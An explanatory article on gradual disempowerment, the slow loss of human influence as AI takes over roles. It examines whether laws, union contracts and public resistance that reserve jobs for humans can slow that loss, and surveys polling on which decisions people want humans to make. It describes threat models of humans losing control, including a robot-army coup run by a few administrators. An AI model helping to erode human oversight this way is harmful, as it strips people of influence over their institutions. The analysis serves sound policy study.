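# Resistance to Automating Human Roles as a Guard Against Gradual Disempowerment

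## Gradual disempowerment and the argument for keeping people in their roles

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace people in them. Companies, ministries and media firms hand work to AI one task at a time, usually for a sensible local reason, until people have little say in what those institutions do. This requires no AI takeover, whereas most older accounts of AI catastrophe describe a sudden event in which one or more systems seize control against their makers' wishes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the concept in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* and argued that the loss could become effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

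Some people argue that resistance to automation slows gradual disempowerment. Resistance here means professions, lawmakers or the public insisting that a human hold a role or make a decision that AI could take over. For example, a patient may want a human surgeon, or a statute may allow only a human judge to pass sentence. Whether resistance can slow disempowerment depends on how people would lose influence.

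### How people would lose influence

*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems, sets out the case as six claims. First, large systems such as economies and governments roughly serve human interests today. They also produce wars and pollution, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Second, voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking help keep them in line. Third, a system that relies less on people and more on capable AI will therefore serve people less well. The argument depends mostly on this claim. Fourth, AI may take over key roles partly because it can follow directions more ruthlessly than people, which would make the systems serve people even less well. Fifth, the harm spreads between systems, since an economy that no longer serves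 people can distort how a government acts, as powerful economic actors have done before. Sixth, people end up losing influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that even if every AI faithfully serves the people who run it, a civilisation can still head towards outcomes that no one wants. He gave the small-scale example of clickbait. Viewers regret watching it, the people who make it know what it is, and anyone who makes something longer and better loses out in the market. Giving all of them perfectly obedient AIs would not change what the market rewards.

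Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken two kinds of human influence. People exert explicit influence on purpose, through votes and purchases. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's labour, judgement and cooperation, and it works without people deliberately exercising it. If a factory cannot run without machinists, its owners have to keep the machinists alive, trained and willing to turn up, even if they think little of them. AI's effect on implicit alignment is more direct, because replacing the machinists removes the owners' reason to look after them.

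In the economy, disempowerment would come through the loss of wages. Most adults can sell their labour for most of their lives, so they have money to spend on what they want, and someone who loses everything can start again. If labour loses its value, people have only their capital, and Duvenaud finds it hard to see how anyone who lost that would recover. Economists reasonably reply that comparative advantage always leaves some wage at which hiring a human is profitable. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks transaction costs would make hiring people unprofitable anyway. Even if the law allowed it, employers would not want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, because supervising them and fixing their mistakes would cost more than the work is worth. Adults could end up in the same position relative to machines. Duvenaud expects people to consider it reckless for a hospital to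 let a human perform surgery. If that happened, one of today's strongest sources of resistance to automation would become a source of pressure for it.

Duvenaud's example for the state is Canada's Covid lockdowns. In his account, public health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns, but the government cut them short because it needed people to keep the economy running. A government that drew its revenue from machines would have had less reason to end them early. But the government may also have been worried about losing the votes of people who were tired of lockdowns, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

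Critics have disputed the paper's later claims more than its early ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to the paper, grants that states lose their incentive to look after citizens whose labour has no value, but disagrees about who ends up with the power. It argues that people would still own the capital, and that the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and every reason to cooperate before they lost control themselves. Power would therefore concentrate in a small group of humans. The notes estimate that the disempowerment of everyone, in a world that has solved the technical problem of alignment, is roughly a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms of the gradual scenarios more broadly.

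This dispute has limited bearing on whether to resist automation, because a nurse or a tax clerk would lose influence either way. Duvenaud similarly argues that a human dictator who did not need human citizens would be just as frightening as a machine government.

### The argument for resistance

Duvenaud also comes closest to stating the argument for keeping people in their roles. Duvenaud would not be very scared of a government made of machines if humans were still indispensable in some important roles, but would find even a government made of humans scary if humans were dispensable everywhere. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", Duvenaud says, since even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

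That thought does not fully make the case for resistance, though. A government needs farmers because people need food, and no law can change that. By contrast, the need for people in reserved roles, meaning roles or decisions that a law, contract or professional rule restricts to humans, comes from the rule itself. A hospital needs a human surgeon because the rules require one, and whoever wrote the rules can change them. The argument for resistance therefore depends on whether a need created by rules can protect people in roughly the way the original need did.

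People also resist automation for different reasons. One is algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for reluctance to rely on an algorithm's judgement even when it is better than a person's. A more reasonable one is the belief that AI is not yet good enough for the job. This performance-based resistance should fade as AI improves. Principle-based resistance is opposition to AI in a role however well it performs, for instance because someone thinks a defendant has a right to a human judge. An argument about the long run therefore has to rely mostly on principle-based resistance.

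Spelled out, the argument has six premises.

1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** This is implicit alignment. The word "partly" leaves room for votes, courts and plain decency.
2. **That need falls as roles pass to AI.** An employer or a state that can get the work done without people has less reason to train them, pay them or put up with their objections.
3. **Insisting on a human keeps a real human decision in place.** The person in the reserved role has to be able to reach a different answer from the machine's, and sometimes has to do so. The alternative is nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping, in which a human formally decides or reviews but in practice does not change the outcome.
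4. **People who keep the role keep skill, understanding and leverage.** Skill is the ability to do the task unaided. Institutional understanding is an organisation's shared knowledge of how its systems work, sufficient to question, repair or replace them. Leverage is the power to change what an institution does by withholding work or cooperation.
5. **The insistence can last under competition.** Firms, professions and countries that keep people in their roles must not lose so much ground to those that don't that they give the practice up.
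6. **No other safeguard does the same at lower cost.** If a tax or a voting reform would preserve as much human influence, paying people to do what a machine does better would be a poor way to get it.

If all six premises hold, resistance is a real safeguard. The argument can also fail in part, with consequences that depend on which premise is false. Suppose doctors came to approve whatever a diagnostic system proposed. They would no longer be making real decisions, but they would keep some leverage as long as they could still diagnose patients without the system and the hospital could not open without them. Or suppose people in reserved roles make real decisions and keep their skills, but competition erodes the rules within a couple of decades. Resistance would then have delayed disempowerment, and the delay may or may not justify the drawbacks of keeping people in those roles.

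Soldiers are the clearest example of how leverage works. Someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president has to persuade many armed people to go along, and, as Duvenaud notes, anyone who doubts the announcement can call a soldier and ask. With a robot army, a few people with administrator access would be enough to carry out the coup. Human soldiers protect everyone else, without any of them making a grand decision, because the plan needs their cooperation and they might refuse.

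The premise about real decisions could fail even if nobody loses a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams' work reflects human values less well than work by people alone, but the teams win because they are faster or more capable, important work would drift away from human values even though people kept their roles. This argument is conditional, but the possibility makes the number of people still in their roles a bad measure of whether resistance is working.

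A converse claim accompanies the six premises, that eroding resistance speeds the transfer of roles to AI. This claim is distinct from the main argument, though people often treat them as the same. Resistance might delay the transfer without protecting anyone, for example if a licensing rule kept a thousand people on salary to press an approve button. Removing resistance might also change little if cost or unreliability is what currently keeps AI out of a role.

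### What the paper expects of mandated oversight

Kulveit and colleagues include rules requiring human oversight among their remedies, along with others such as taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes. But they conclude that such rules will mostly be a stopgap, because requiring a human sacrifices some of the value AI would have produced, which gives firms and governments a reason to get around the requirement. Duvenaud sounds even more pessimistic in the interview, and predicts that politicians across the political spectrum will promise to keep humans in the loop and then fail to do it.

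A temporary rule that keeps human judgement in place can still be worth having. Duvenaud describes the present as a window in which people have a good deal of influence over their institutions but coordinate badly. As AI improves, their influence will shrink and their ability to coordinate will grow, and it is unclear whether they will still have meaningful influence once coordination is easy. On this view, the rule is useful if it lasts until then, even if it would collapse soon afterwards, but a rule that collapses earlier will mostly have cost money.

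*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rejects keeping people in their roles if strong evidence shows that AI is deeply aligned. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a better-motivated and more capable system could be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks a good future probably involves handing most decisions to AI, provided that people would approve of how it had been running things if it asked them. Neither side defends keeping human decision-makers forever, but they differ over how much evidence of alignment a society should require before handing over decisions, and whether it could take them back if the evidence turned out to be wrong. The case for resisting automation is much stronger for people who doubt that society could take those decisions back.

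### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

The later premises are about what resistance does, and evidence from hospitals, courts and cockpits can help test them. The claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them is historical, and people dispute it because institutions also answer to votes, law and norms. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, argued that if AI replaced every British worker quite suddenly, it is not obvious that Britain would start to become autocratic. People would still want elections, and they would still have money and the means to make trouble. Wiblin also doubted that rivalry between states would be fierce enough to force a prime minister to strip citizens of their rights. Duvenaud largely conceded the point about speed, but he expects support for democracy and people's ability to object to weaken over time.

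History gives the premise some support. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed explanations of why democracies arose and lasted, and found three reasons why rulers might have shared power in their own interest. Growing equality made redistribution less threatening to the rich. Mass armies needed willing recruits, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars. Industry needed educated workers, though von Knebel acknowledges a problem with this explanation, since schooling took decades to pay off and no single factory owner gained much from it. Large-scale automation could weaken all three of these reasons.

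The review finds fear of revolt a weaker explanation. This matters for the argument about roles because, if rulers gave ground to get soldiers, taxes and skilled work from people, then being useful has protected people better than being dangerous. But the evidence is thin. It is largely the lack of a correlation between democracy and gun ownership, from which little can be inferred about strikes or riots. The review also cites Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as countries where elites extended the vote to head off unrest.

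A bigger problem with relying on von Knebel's review is that it mainly covers transitions that rulers led or helped along. Von Knebel set aside most other factors, such as a country's past experience of political pluralism or the presence of democratic neighbours, as less central and harder to influence. A review designed this way will tend to find that the needs of elites explain a lot. We can't use it to determine how much of democracy's survival depends on those needs and how much on habits and laws that might outlast them. Oil-funded states are the natural place to look for an answer because their governments depend less on their citizens' work, and Duvenaud cites both Saudi Arabia and Norway.

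Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has replied to the objection from votes and law. As Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises it, elections, courts, public pressure and the threat of strikes could all formally remain but stop having much effect, because an elite with powerful AI would no longer need other people to carry out even its largest projects. If that is right, explicit influence has depended on implicit alignment all along, and the objection is much weaker. However, the reply also raises a problem for resistance, because a rule reserving a role for people could likewise stay in force after it had stopped constraining anyone.

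## How laws, professions and contracts keep roles for humans

A rule can stay in force without constraining anyone, and how easily this happens depends partly on what the rule protects. The strictest rules reserve a whole role for a human. Others let AI do the work but give a human the power to overrule it, require a human to review a proposed decision before it takes effect, or let the person affected ask for a human afterwards. Some contracts set a minimum number of staff. The weakest rules only require an institution to disclose that it uses AI.

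A rule's effect also depends on who can waive it and who enforces it. A company can often get its customers to sign away a protection that belongs to them individually, but it has to lobby a legislature to remove one that customers can't waive.

### Roles only a human may hold

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, which became law in 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions or make independent therapeutic decisions. AI may draft treatment plans if the therapist reviews and approves them.

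A therapist needs a client's written consent to use AI on a recording of a session, but the client can't waive the ban on AI conducting the session. A company selling AI therapy in Illinois therefore has to hire licensed therapists to conduct the sessions or leave the market. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and, after a hearing, can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each one. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the fines a large company could face depend on whether the department counts products, users or conversations. The Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. This gives AI companies a reason to market their chatbots as self-help, although it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as "materials".

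Judging is another role that many people want to reserve for humans. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), a draft that the court put out for comment in June, would give judicial officers exclusive authority over questions of law, fact and justice. Courts could not reach any judgment by algorithm alone, and they could not use AI to score someone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, even as advice to a judge. A chief justice who recorded reasons could relax many of the regulations for a particular court or system, but no one could relax these two bans. Committees of judges would enforce them and could suspend a system that broke them, so the judiciary would largely police itself. The regulations were still a draft in November, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026).

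The draft requires court officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but this safeguard is weaker because the responsible officer can skip the check by writing down a reason. A judge still could not base a judgment solely on AI output, but an unverified summary of the evidence might strongly influence the judgment.

Company law contains older rules of this kind. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being rather than another company, while the UK requires at least one director to be. Shareholders can't waive either rule. Both are easy to comply with because they don't govern how directors make decisions. A director who followed an AI's advice on every vote would still comply, but might breach other duties, such as the British duty to exercise independent judgement.

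### A veto over the system

The EU's AI Act requires a human veto over systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse any output, stop the system safely, or decide not to use it. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

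Article 14 does not require anyone to use the veto. A bank's overseer might never overrule its credit-scoring system, and the system would still meet the requirement as long as the overseer understood the system and could have overruled it. That may be reasonable if the system is usually right, but it means a system can comply with Article 14 even when human oversight is only nominal.

People whom the system affects can't waive the requirement, and national market surveillance authorities must enforce it. These authorities will have trouble telling whether a human veto is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, and that tests of compliance are likely to be complex. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act,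 the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has told companies exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be, although most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

### Review before a decision takes effect

A veto lets the machine's answer stand unless someone objects. If the rules instead require prior review, a human must agree before anything happens, so the institution needs enough reviewers to keep up with its decisions.

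California applies this to health insurers, which often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. SB 1120 bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician or another competent clinician may deny or modify a request, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

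Insurers can probably let software approve routine requests, because the restriction covers refusals much more clearly than approvals. Insurance staff who are not clinicians can approve a request, and the ban on AI decisions does not mention approvals. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, but it refers back to the rule on denials and modifications.

Under the statute, an insurer must make sure its software considers the individual patient's records and does not rely solely on group data. When the insurer refuses or changes care, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. It must decide ordinary requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. The statute sets no minimum time that a clinician must spend on a case.

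Patients can't waive these requirements. The California Department of Managed Health Care enforces them against health plans and will audit denial rates, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The department can impose a penalty for each failure, and a health plan that wilfully violates the rules commits a crime, according to the California Legislature's (2025) digest of the bill. These penalties are tougher than the one in Illinois. Denial rates can show that an insurer refuses unusually often, but auditors would need other evidence to find out whether the clinician had read the file.

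The AI Act also requires prior review in one area, remote biometric identification, which includes picking out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Individuals can't waive this check, but EU or national law can drop it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match in those areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

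### Review on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan could be such a decision.

Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, lists the only three exceptions to this right in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. In practice, this means a human gets involved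 after the software has produced a decision, if someone asks.

Individuals can therefore waive the initial protection by consenting, though they keep the right to human intervention afterwards. When a law authorises the automated decision, Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but does not specify that human intervention must be one of them. A government could in principle automate decisions about its citizens with a weaker guarantee of human review than a bank must give its borrowers, which is a concern for anyone worried about states that no longer need people.

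National data protection authorities enforce Article 22. An organisation that uses the contract or consent exception needs a way for people to reach a human and enough staff to respond. The number depends on how many people complain, so a lender could make a million decisions with a handful of reviewers. Review on request may correct individual mistakes well, but it keeps few people in their roles. An organisation can also avoid the article by involving a human earlier, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Courts have had to rule on how much involvement is enough.

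### Staffing minimums and disclosure

A staffing minimum is much easier to check. The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, has one in its current contract with the studios, which runs until May 2030. According to the union's summary, the contract requires two writers to be employed during production in addition to the showrunner, the person in charge of a series. From January 2027 the requirement will extend to some pay-television and big-budget streaming series.

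Studios comply by hiring the required number of writers. If a studio doesn't, the Guild can take a claim to arbitration. The Guild and the studios can change the number when they next bargain. The requirement is not one of the contract's AI clauses, but it would keep two people employed however much of the work AI did, whether they made all the important creative decisions or hardly any.

Disclosure laws let the institution decide even how many staff to keep. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical information must tell them so and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed need no notice, which gives clinics a mild incentive to keep clinicians checking them. State licensing bodies and medical boards enforce the law. A clinic can comply by adding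 a paragraph to its message template, and patients can't waive the notice or insist on anything more.

### Three motives for the same rule

People may support requiring a human in a role because they want to protect the person affected, protect workers' income, or keep humans in control. Their motive affects what they would accept as a substitute.

Illinois lawmakers said they wanted to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Someone with that motive might accept an AI therapist that had passed good clinical trials, so this resistance is largely performance-based. The motive of protecting workers' income is different, because their income needs more protection as AI improves. But money can satisfy that motive, and workers whose employer kept paying them might not mind much what the AI did.

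In practice, the motives behind such laws are mixed. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, co-sponsored SB 1120, and its president, Tanya Spirtos, told the California Senate that AI should never replace a trained physician's expertise and compassion. But doctors also lose paid work when insurers refuse treatment. A law that restricts refusals and leaves approvals mostly alone suits patients and doctors equally well, so we can't tell from its text which motive mattered more. It fits the goal of human control less well, because software that approved claims without a clinician would still be deciding how to spend a great deal of money.

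The Writers Guild's 2023 agreement shows most clearly how a motive shapes a rule. A rewrite normally pays less than a new screenplay. But if a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it, Article 72, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023), requires the studio to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus a supplement for working without assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material in determining the writing credit. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise that screenplay, the second writer is entitled only to the rewrite minimum, because there is now a human's screenplay to rewrite.

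Article 72 therefore removes most of what a studio would save by getting its first draft from AI, but it does much less to keep AI out of the writing. According to the Guild's summary of the 2023 terms, AI can't write literary material, but this is a matter of definition. AI is not a person, so it is not a "writer" and its output is not "literary material". If a writer uses AI with the studio's consent, the finished work does count as literary material, and the clause doesn't limit how much of it the AI may have produced. Studios can't force writers to use AI, but they can forbid it, for instance because AI text might weaken the copyright.

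Screenwriters could thus earn as much as ever while AI wrote most of what reached the screen, without anyone breaking the agreement. That would only partly guard against gradual disempowerment, because writers would keep their wages and some bargaining power but human judgement would shape culture less. The Guild's 2026 contract keeps these terms and now also requires studios to notify the Guild when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, so that it can ask to discuss payment. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* advises writers to refuse AI transcription of their pitches, because a transcript amounts to free written material.

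People who cared mainly about human control would write different rules, such as one in India's draft that would require every high court to keep a plan for carrying on essential work by manual or other means when AI fails, and to test it periodically. This would not affect wages, and most litigants would never notice it. But a court that could not function without its AI would struggle to switch it off, however much authority the rules gave its judges. People can also want human control without wanting less AI. The same draft sets a presumption in favour of adopting AI and requires courts to give written reasons for refusing a tool.

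### The customer who refuses a chatbot

A customer who keeps typing "agent" until a person joins the chat seems to be resisting automation, because she is a member of the public insisting on a human in a role that AI could fill.

The kind of resistance depends on her reasons, though. If she objects because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding her, her resistance is performance-based, and she may be happy to use a better one. If she wants a refund that the chatbot has no authority to grant, she may only want someone or something that can grant it, not a human in particular. If she would insist on a person even when the chatbot could solve her problem faster, her resistance is principle-based.

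A customer who refuses to use a company's chatbot has not created a role reserved for humans, because the company can ignore her. It might keep a few agents for customers like her, but make them wait longer or charge them extra. And if the agent she reaches has to follow the same script as the chatbot, she talks to a person who can't decide anything. Her refusal counts as resistance, but it can only keep people in the role if enough other customers also refuse, so that replacing the agents would cost the company more than it saves.

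The law gives customers some help. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the AI Act, explains that the Act includes transparency duties for systems that interact with people, such as chatbots, because of the risk of impersonation or deceit. These duties matter because customers can hardly refuse a chatbot if they think it is a person. Customers can also demand a human review if an automated system denies them a loan under the contract or consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

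Someone in Illinois who would rather confide in an AI than in a therapist may have the opposite complaint, because no company can lawfully offer AI therapy there. The ban doesn't depend on what individual clients want, so it can survive even if most of them come to find AI more convenient. But it is harder to justify to people who can't afford a human therapist.

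## Which decisions the public wants humans to make

Illinois can keep its ban on AI therapy if individual clients object, but probably not for long if most voters do. The future of such rules therefore depends partly on whether the public's resistance is performance-based or principle-based. Surveys by several research groups help show how common each kind is and which roles it protects.

### Separating performance from principle

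The most direct attempt is *Performance or Principle* (Friis and Riley, 2025), in which two Harvard Business School researchers surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each participant read the official descriptions of ten random occupations and rated each one twice. They first said whether AI, given what it can do now, should assist with the job's core tasks or take them over. They then answered again, imagining AI that outperformed people at those tasks at a much lower cost. Opposition that disappears in the second rating is performance-based, while any that remains may be principle-based.

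SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article that a Shanghai university republished, reports that a majority supported automating 30% of the occupations studied with present AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. Support for using AI as an assistant was about 94% with present AI and almost 96% with the more advanced AI.

Friis and Riley found that 70% of occupations at first lacked majority support for automation, and 42% still lacked it when AI was better and cheaper. So only about four in ten of the occupations without a majority gained one, though support may have risen in the others without reaching half. These figures support a weaker claim than Friis and Riley's conclusion that doubts about performance explain the resistance in most occupations.

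To identify principled objections more directly, the researchers built a scale of moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it works. Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) quote two of its seven statements in *Morally Repugnant AI*, a university seminar. One is that the job "should remain off-limits to machines" no matter how advanced AI becomes, and the other is that the participant would feel betrayed on finding out that the job involved AI. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 1 to 7. They counted an occupation as off limits only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its mean score was above 4, the neutral midpoint.

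About 12% of occupations met that standard. Clergy scored highest (5.91), followed by childcare workers (5.86), marriage and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges and similar officials (5.62), and athletes (5.52). Funeral directors and artists also met it. At the low end were file clerks (2.17), search marketing strategists (2.31), transportation planners (2.38) and switchboard operators (2.52).

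The 12% is probably an underestimate. Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so the confidence intervals are wide and an occupation had to score well above 4 to count as off-limits. A larger survey would probably have moved some ambivalent occupations into the off-limits group and others into the permissible one. The figure is a share of occupations rather than jobs, so a rare occupation counts as much as a common one.

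That leaves roughly 30% of occupations, including nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers, that were not clearly off limits but still lacked majority support for automation when AI was described as better and cheaper. Participants may not have believed that AI could run a reactor more safely than a person. Or they may have had milder principles that fall short of moral repugnance, such as wanting bakers to keep their jobs. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, which lead to different predictions because only the disbelief would fade once AI had a good record.

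The distinction between performance and principle also depends on what counts as good performance. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,000 people about AI working as judges, doctors, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Participants rated how much each job requires each of eight traits, including warmth, sincerity and fairness, how far AI could display those traits at its full potential, and how much they feared AI in that job. People feared AI more in jobs where they thought it would fall short of the requirements.

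On this account, a parishioner who rejects an AI priest because it can't be sincere is partly judging its performance, and she might change her mind if AI came to seem sincere. Friis and Riley asked people to imagine AI that was better at a job's core tasks, but some participants may not have thought of sincerity as one of a priest's tasks. So some of the resistance that looks principled in their survey may not be permanent.

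### The final say over other people

The Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 and found much less willingness to hand decisions to AI. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier access to a medical procedure, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted AI kept out entirely. In hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final decision, as would 26% in parole.

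These results seem to conflict with the public's willingness to automate 58% of occupations, largely because the surveys asked about different things. Most occupations involve little direct power over anyone else's life, whereas all five of the Rutgers decisions determine whether a person gets something important, such as a job or release from prison. The surveys agree where they overlap. Administrative law judges, who rule on disputes between citizens and government agencies, had one of the highest repugnance scores.

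An occupation also includes many tasks. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals how they used generative AI, and found that people were willing to use it for some of their tasks but not others. One academic used it to get the key points for a lecture but would not let it write the whole lecture, because then the lecture would not be her contribution. Similarly, someone might let AI do most of a loan officer's work and still want a person to decide on refusals.

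The surveys also count different things. Friis and Riley report the share of occupations that a majority would automate, while Rutgers reports the share of people who hold a view. If 45% of the public supported automating every occupation, Friis and Riley would find no occupation with majority support. An occupation can also count towards the 58% even if nearly half of its raters object.

The 58% figure also depends on AI being better and cheaper than people, a condition that the Rutgers questions, as the university describes them, don't include. It is fairer to compare the Rutgers results with the 30% of occupations that people would automate today.

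Sampling explains less of the gap. Both teams filled demographic quotas instead of drawing people at random, so both samples could differ from the public in ways that quotas don't correct. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, recruits its panel by randomly selecting home addresses, so its results are a useful check. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) asked 5,023 members of that panel how big a role AI should have in ten areas. Sixty per cent said it should have no role in deciding how to govern the country, and 47% said the same about selecting jurors. The figures were higher for judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) and advising people about their faith in God (73%).

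Pew's random sample also includes many outright refusals, but majorities accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims (70%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). Both are powerful functions of the state, and a mistake in either can do serious harm. "At least a small role" covers anything from sorting files to naming the suspect, so people may have been picturing software that produces leads for an investigator to check.

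Public support for AI in fraud work depends on how the question is worded. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* lists fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is capable but people reject it. Yet 70% of Pew's respondents wanted AI to help search for financial crimes. These views are consistent if people want AI to assist human examiners but not replace them.

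### Opposition to AI in general

Some people object to AI itself more than to its use in any particular role. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports two studies of attitudes to four AI applications. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. A single underlying tendency to see AI as a moral issue best explained people's attitudes across all four applications.

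This finding and the idea that principled resistance is limited to a small set of occupations could both be true, although they seem to conflict. People who oppose AI everywhere would raise the repugnance scores of all occupations, including file clerks, and the large gap between file clerks and clergy would come from everyone else. If so, a proposal to reserve a role for humans would start with support from people who would reserve almost any role, but would also need the votes of people who care about that role in particular.

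Careful reasoning could also explain why opponents refuse to budge, which the paper treats as a sign that moral intuition drives their views. Someone who had concluded after careful thought that defendants are owed a human judge would also say that a better AI judge made no difference. It is also harder to stick to that position when the alternative is a two-year wait for a hearing than when answering a researcher's question.

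### Courts, governments and armies

Even within the United States, the preference for human judges varies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng in which Americans generally preferred human judges to AI ones, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority population did. This may be because people who expect human judges to treat them unfairly have less reason to insist on a human judge. If so, support for human judges depends partly on how fairly they treat people.

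The review also cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 42% of Americans found it acceptable for an algorithm to assess the risk posed by people up for parole. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 26% of respondents would let AI assist with parole decisions. The questions and samples differ too much to show that support fell, but there is no sign that people became more comfortable with the idea as the technology improved.

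The survey by Dong and colleagues also found more fear of AI in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, especially of AI judges and doctors, than in Turkey, Japan and China, according to idw, a German science news service. This fear may partly explain why India's draft court rules ban judgments by algorithm alone, although courts have many other reasons to protect judges' authority. Fear is also an imperfect measure of resistance, since people can fear something and still think it worth having.

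Some surveys find a good deal of openness to AI in government. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a non-profit that runs regular international surveys about AI. In its *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

CIP's result doesn't contradict Pew's finding that 60% of Americans want no AI in governing. CIP asked whether AI *could* make better decisions, and someone can answer yes and still want people to govern. CIP also surveys many countries, and its AI-enabled interface may attract people who are already comfortable with AI. Even so, political resistance that depends on people thinking AI performs worse than humans may be unreliable, because more than a third of these participants already thought AI would do better.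 The consultancy BCG (2026) similarly found citizens increasingly ready for AI in digital public services, though nearly two-thirds wanted human oversight. BCG advises governments on such projects, so its claim that governments have a mandate to embrace AI deserves some caution.

People are more accepting of military AI than the campaign against "killer robots" might suggest. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

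The researchers also measured principled opposition by asking, for example, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who scored high on it were less supportive of the autonomous lethal system, but about as supportive as everyone else of military AI overall. Even for the lethal system, believing that AI generally benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as principled opposition did. The question described a defensive system, so an offensive one might well have met more resistance.

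### What people hand over in practice

Workers' preferences for their own jobs are a separate matter from the public's, since workers know which parts are tedious. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed workers about 844 tasks and compiled their answers in the WORKBank database. Workers welcomed automation of some tasks, particularly because it would free up time for more valuable work, though their views varied a great deal by sector. According to a summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they also wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

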